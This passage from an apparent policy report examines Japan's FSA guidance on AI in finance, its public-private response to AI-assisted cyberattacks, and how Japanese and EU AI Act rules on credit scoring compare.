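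The answers on inside information and solicitation do not set limits within which a firm is safe. Neither do the risk-reduction examples, since a firm could adopt all of them and still break the law. A written reply under the grey-zone procedure offers much more assurance, but only for the plan and the rule the firm asked about.

So far, the FSA has given firms one clear permission and several ways to ask for more. That is a modest result for a policy that promised safe harbours, but the agency probably could not have set precise limits by March 2026, when firms were only beginning to use generative AI with customers.

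### Two criticisms from the industry

The best-developed criticisms come from two research institutes with ties to a securities group and a life insurer. Both want the FSA to be more specific, although regulated companies often complain that rules are too detailed.

Daiwa Institute of Research argues that the FSA has yet to define and classify the risks of AI, or to spell out firms' legal duties. It would like a common standard similar to the US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026. The Treasury led the work, and the Federal Reserve and more than 100 financial institutions took part. They adapted a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and set 230 "control objectives", which cover an AI system from planning to retirement. The objectives vary with how far a firm has adopted AI, so a small bank running its first trial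 has less to do than a bank that relies on AI throughout its business.

A Japanese equivalent would help with the question about data scientists, since a control objective can describe adequate protection of information, but it would do little to settle what solicitation means in a Japanese statute. It could also become less voluntary than it looks. Daiwa expects supervisors to use the US framework as a benchmark even though it is not binding, and examiners might then ask a firm to justify every objective it had left out.

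The FSA had in effect already answered this criticism in Version 1.1. It thinks it is difficult to set rules in advance for a technology that changes so fast, and hopes that shared practice will develop as firms settle on concrete uses. It also intends to draw on the work of international bodies. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, issued a final report on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly (Bank of Japan, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*, 2026). The FSA could use this report as a common standard instead of writing its own.

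Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2026) argues in *AI時代の金融商品取引規制* that securities regulation developed around a human who approaches a customer, proposes a product and explains it. The institute doubts whether a firm can show that a product is suitable by relying on an AI's inference of the customer's appetite for risk from past trades and searches. It is equally unsure about the duty to explain a product when the AI words each explanation differently and the firm may be unable to reproduce it later.

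If an AI agent proposes each trade and the customer approves it, the customer has essentially made the decision. But if the customer only sets a general policy and the agent trades by itself, the firm may be carrying on discretionary investment management, which is a different regulated business. The institute is more certain that a firm that offers AI to customers is directly responsible to them, because AI cannot bear legal liability under current law.

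The criticism applies more to practice than to the wording of the law. The general interpretation of solicitation does not require a human speaker, so the FSA can apply it to a machine without amending the Act. But compliance officers learned what a proper explanation looks like from years of working with salespeople, and they have no such experience with AI that gives unscripted answers.

The institute wants the FSA to put its expectations into its supervisory guidelines and its principles on serving customers' interests, and does not think an entirely new set of rules is the only solution. These expectations would include disclosing the use of AI, managing conflicts of interest, involving a person in important decisions and keeping records that others can check. Several of these are already among Version 1.1's examples, but a supervisor can press a firm much harder over supervisory guidelines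 than over examples in a discussion paper. The proposal fits the FSA's stated preference for revising guidance before law. The institute adds that the FSA will need to learn how to examine screen designs and recommendation algorithms.

### The response to AI cyberattacks

In spring 2026 the FSA was far more specific about another danger, attackers using the most capable AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in financial firms' software. On 24 April it brought together the heads of the three megabanks, the stock exchange group and the Bank of Japan. The agency's magazine, アクセスFSA (2026), reports that Katayama, the minister responsible for the FSA, argued that finance is unusually exposed because its systems are closely connected and work in real time, so an attack can quickly disturb markets or public confidence.

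A working group met on 14 May. Its members, listed in the FSA's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting …”* (2026), include banks, industry associations, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Japan AISI. The FSA and Japan AISI therefore work together, at least on cybersecurity. The FSA keeps the details of the discussions confidential.

The result was the FSA's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions …”* (2026), dated 22 May. The Bank of Japan issued it jointly, as Dai-ichi Life Research Institute notes in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* (2026). It sets out nine measures, with a suggested timeframe of about one month, and calls for top executives to be directly involved. Firms are to identify their most important systems, starting with those open to the internet, such as online banking, and prepare for many security patches, for example by checking that their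 suppliers' contracts cover patching at night and on holidays.

The FSA also suggests that firms consider testing patches less extensively so they can install them faster, and warns executives that this may cause more system failures. It says firms should set criteria for shutting down an important service themselves if the danger of attack becomes too great. This advice is based on the financial sector's existing cybersecurity guidelines.

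Amari (2026), in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, calls the document an "emergency directive", but the FSA calls it a request. The document contains no penalties, although a bank that ignored it could expect hard questions from its supervisor. Amari also reports that Japan's major financial institutions gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that both defenders and attackers can use to find weaknesses, and that OpenAI promised selected banks access to its own cybersecurity model.

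The FSA can evidently write detailed expectations about AI within weeks, and without new legislation, when it thinks the danger is urgent. It had an easier task here than with AI advisers, because banks already know how to patch software and mainly had to do it faster. Firms have no equally familiar routine for checking whether a chatbot has given a customer suitable investment advice.

The FSA published its strategic priorities for 2026–27 on 15 September. Reuters' headline mentioned closer monitoring of property lending and of risk across the financial system, but not AI. AI-assisted cyberattacks would fit under system-wide risk, since Katayama's main worry in April was how far an attack could spread.

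## How does Japan's model compare with the EU AI Act in finance?

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI in finance as high-risk and sets binding requirements for them. Consumer lending is the clearest example. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to score applicants for personal loans, and a loan officer makes the final decision but usually follows the score. In the EU, the bank will have to meet a detailed list of AI duties, while in Japan it has to work out what ordinary banking and privacy law require, with help from voluntary guidance.

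The EU's high-risk duties do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. For now, EU banks are preparing for them.

### The bank in the EU

Point 5(b) of the Act's Annex III lists AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, except AI used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) adds AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring systems do. The list does not include credit scoring of companies, so the corporate lending system MUFG Bank has with Sakana AI would fall outside point 5(b).

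A bank's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. If a bank buys the model, the vendor is the provider, but the bank takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system (Article 25).

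Most of the provider's work comes before launch:

- It has to identify risks to applicants' rights, reduce them and keep doing so throughout the system's life (Article 9).
- It has to check that the training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias (Article 10).
- It has to document how the system works and build it to keep logs (Articles 11 and 12).
- It has to explain the system's limits to the deployer and design it so that a person can understand and override it (Articles 13 and 14).

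The EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring are binding, but the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody independent has to check the model before the bank uses it (Article 43). The provider must also register the system in an EU database (Article 49).

As deployer, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI (Article 26). Before first use, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights (Article 27). According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this assessment covers how often the bank will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks to those people, human oversight, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank submits the results to the authority, and it can reuse parts of its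 data protection assessment.

Banks get some allowances because financial law already regulates their governance. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, following those rules is enough to meet a bank's duty to monitor an AI system. The bank can keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records. If it is the system's provider, following the rules also meets the requirement for a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents (Article 17(4)). The allowances reduce duplicate paperwork, but the bank must still test its data and assess the effect on applicants' rights.

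The national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act against banks (Article 74(6)). As in Japan, the authority that already supervises a bank also oversees its AI, but the EU supervisor gets a second statute to enforce, with its own fines. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, puts the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. Article 99(4) sets the same ceiling for providers, and for large firms the higher of the two amounts applies.

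### Rights that EU borrowers already have

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an applicant rejected by the bank will be able to ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. EU borrowers already have stronger rights under other laws.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has since replaced its percentage score with a scale from 0 to 999 points, which consumers can recalculate.

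The new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives its implementation date as 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, Article 18 gives that consumer the right to an explanation, to put their case and to have the lender review the decision. EU countries have to put this into national law, and some may be late. Even so, the EU's most useful protection for the applicant comes from a lending law, which is the kind of law Japan prefers to rely on.

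### The bank in Japan

Japanese law has no high-risk category for AI. A bank does not have to register its scoring model, assess the model's effect on rights or get approval just because the model uses AI.

The Banking Act still requires the bank to run its business properly, explain important matters to customers and protect their information. Under the FSA's guidelines, supervisors also check whether a bank is ready to explain, as far as possible, why it refused a loan. The Money Lending Business Act is stricter for non-bank consumer lenders. They must check that a borrower can repay, and generally cannot lend if the borrower's total debt to such lenders would exceed a third of annual income, whatever an AI model predicts.

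Under Japan's privacy law, the bank must specify what it uses personal data for. According to Version 1.1, experts at the AI Public-Private Forum thought customers could often expect a firm to automate work it already did. That reasoning probably covers a model trained on loan repayments, but it is harder to apply to shopping records, which some lenders told the FSA they used for scoring. Unlike the GDPR, the privacy law has no general rule on automated decisions.

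The FSA warns that a model trained on too little data, or on data skewed towards one region or group, may treat some customers unfairly. If a bank finds such a problem, the FSA advises it to consider whether its earlier decisions had the same fault. This is good advice because the model was trained on those decisions. But the FSA does not set a test for fairness, and Japan has no general statute against discrimination by private businesses.

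A bank may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias. The European Union's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends that permission to deployers. In March 2026 the Japanese government was considering letting firms obtain sensitive data without consent solely to produce statistics. That might help banks test for bias, depending on the final wording.

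The FSA is firmest on explanation. It says a bank needs to be able to verify and explain for itself that important decisions, such as lending, were reasonable. The bank should consider the model's training data and whether its own staff and systems properly record and monitor the output. For generative AI, it should also consider the prompts and any documents the system retrieved. Some lenders use outside tools to show which factors most influenced a score. The FSA accepts that nobody can fully explain generative AI, and asks firms for information that is necessary and technically possible to provide.

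### If the Japanese bank cannot explain its decisions

A bank faces no penalty simply for failing to meet the AI Discussion Paper's expectation, and the FSA has not said how it would respond. An examiner would probably start by asking how the bank tests the model and who can overrule it. If the answers suggested poor controls, the FSA could demand a formal report under Article 24 of the Banking Act or inspect the bank under Article 25. Under Article 26 it could suspend part of the bank's business or order improvements, which might mean retesting the model or no longer using it.

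One unexplained refusal is unlikely to lead to an order. Thousands that nobody at the bank could check would be much more serious, because they would suggest the bank did not understand its own lending.

A loan applicant refused by a Japanese bank has fewer options than one refused by an EU bank. They can complain, ask to see the personal data the bank holds about them and have factual errors corrected, but they have no general right to a human review. They can also sue, though they would have to show that the bank acted unlawfully and caused them a loss. This is difficult because a bank can generally choose its borrowers and holds most of the evidence. Japanese banks are therefore accountable for their models mainly to the FSA, whereas EU banks are also accountable to the applicants they refuse.

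| | Bank in the EU | Bank in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | High-risk under Annex III, point 5(b) | No special status |
| Before first use | Self-assessment by the provider, registration and a rights assessment | No AI-specific steps; voluntary guidance |
| Bias | Binding duty to examine training data | FSA advice, without a set test |
| Human oversight | Required by Articles 14 and 26 | Recommended in guidance |
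| Refused applicant | Explanation and review under consumer credit law; AI Act explanation from December 2027 | No general right to an explanation or review; guidelines ask banks to be ready to give reasons |
| Main supervisor | National financial supervisor | FSA |
| Sanctions | AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Banking Act orders, with penalties for disobedience |
| AI-specific duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | None that are binding |

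### The EU timetable

The high-risk duties for credit scoring were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, a date that still appears in older comparisons, including the one Daiwa Institute of Research published in April. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

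The rules for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), but they can only enforce rules that already apply, such as the bans on certain uses of AI.

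The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these standards will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, which makes them the Act's closest equivalent to a safe harbour. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that only one had appeared by then, on quality management. Many national authorities were also late to prepare.

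Some banks may not have to comply by the new date, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could avoid the new rules by leaving an old scoring model unchanged, though most banks will need to update their models eventually.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The amendment did not delay the separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These duties have applied since August 2025 and mainly concern documentation and copyright, with extra safety duties for the most powerful models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or remove it from the EU market (Articles 91 to 93), and fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher (Article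 101).

A bank that only uses such a model is not its provider. But if it builds a credit-scoring system around the model, the high-risk duties will apply to that system.

Japan has no equivalent power over model makers. The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate and give guidance but sets no penalties. The amending bill outlined in November 2026 would bring Japan closer to the EU on the most capable models, but it would not create a high-risk category for credit scoring.

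### When the EU Act reaches Japanese firms

The Act can apply to a company with no office in the EU. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out three situations that matter most for Japanese finance:

- A Japanese technology company sells a scoring system to a French bank. It is a provider on the EU market, wherever it is based.
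- A Japanese bank's German subsidiary scores local consumers. It is a deployer in the EU.
- A bank in Tokyo runs the model and sends scores to that subsidiary. The Act covers the Tokyo bank as well because the subsidiary uses the output in the EU.

The Act does not cover a Tokyo bank that scores a Tokyo resident for a loan in Japan, even if the applicant is a German citizen. The Act's phrase "used in the Union" does not clearly settle whether it covers the bank when a person living in Paris applies for a loan on a flat in Japan. The applicant receives the decision in the EU, but the bank uses the score in Tokyo.

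The Act may influence Japanese financial groups even where it does not legally apply. Some large groups told the FSA that they had written one AI policy for the whole group and then adapted the detailed procedures to each country's law. A group that builds its controls to EU standards may find it cheaper to use some of them in Japan too.

### Flexibility against certainty

Japan's approach is easier to change. The FSA can revise its guidance without the Diet's approval, whereas the EU needed an amending law to move a deadline. A Japanese bank can also try a new scoring model without documenting how it meets every requirement in the Act. Avoiding this paperwork matters most to small banks, which have few specialists to do it.

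In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU asks too much of high-risk AI systems and that the amendment was mostly cosmetic because it postponed the requirements without fixing them. The delay supports part of this criticism, since banks had to plan for duties without the standards that would show how to meet them. The new deadline helps only if the remaining standards arrive well before it.

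The EU's advantage is that a bank knows which questions it has to answer. It can write them into vendor contracts and give them to its auditors, while a Japanese bank has no agreed standard for when it has done enough. The certainty is limited, however, because EU banks must still judge whether their data is "sufficiently representative", and two careful banks could disagree.

The EU is also clearly stronger on redress, but Japan could give loan applicants a right to an explanation and a human review by amending its lending laws, without an AI statute. The right could apply to every automated decision, whether or not the software counts as AI, which would suit the FSA's technology-neutral policy. However, banks might then avoid accurate models they could not easily explain.

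Daiwa Institute of Research notes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has no AI-specific rules, but applies a general duty to consumers and holds named senior managers responsible. A country can therefore combine light-touch AI policy with quite demanding financial law.

### Evidence on adoption and trust

Japanese financial institutions took up generative AI quickly under the current system. The share using it rose from about 30% in the Bank of Japan's 2024 survey to about half in its 2025 survey. About 80% were already using, trying or considering it in 2024.

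The EU's general statistics have no good match for the Bank of Japan's figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, but its survey leaves out banks and insurers. A comparison would mostly be between banks and businesses in other industries, such as hotels and factories.

Even perfectly comparable surveys would not show that regulation caused the difference. The EU's high-risk duties had not started when these surveys took place, so they could have affected adoption only if firms acted in anticipation. Most generative AI in Japanese finance summarises, translates or searches documents for staff, uses that the EU Act mostly does not regulate. Labour shortages, bank size and the quality of tools in the local language could all affect adoption more than the law does.

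After December 2027, researchers could run a better test by comparing how quickly EU banks adopt AI for scoring consumers, which the Act covers, and for scoring companies, which it does not. If consumer scoring fell behind only after the duties began, that would be reasonable evidence that the duties slowed adoption.

The evidence on trust is less favourable to Japan. The international survey that the government's experts cited found very low confidence in existing rules. However, it predates the AI Promotion Act and covered AI in general. People may trust their bank more than a chatbot, or may know little about the laws that already protect them. The survey shows that the absence of strict AI rules had not reassured the public, but it does not show that a Japanese version of the EU Act would do so.

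### International common ground

The two systems are likely to be more alike in daily supervision than in law. The Financial Stability Board's October 2026 report on sound practices, which the Bank of Japan announced, is not binding, but the Board's members include both Japanese and EU authorities.

The Board's November 2024 report, which Version 1.1 summarises, had already given supervisors a common list of concerns: heavy dependence on a few AI suppliers, cyberattacks, weak control of models, and markets in which many firms' AI systems react to the same signals in the same way. The EU Act's credit-scoring rules do little about this last risk. A bank in Frankfurt and a bank in Tokyo could each have a fair, well-documented model and still cut lending at the same moment because they bought their models from the same company.
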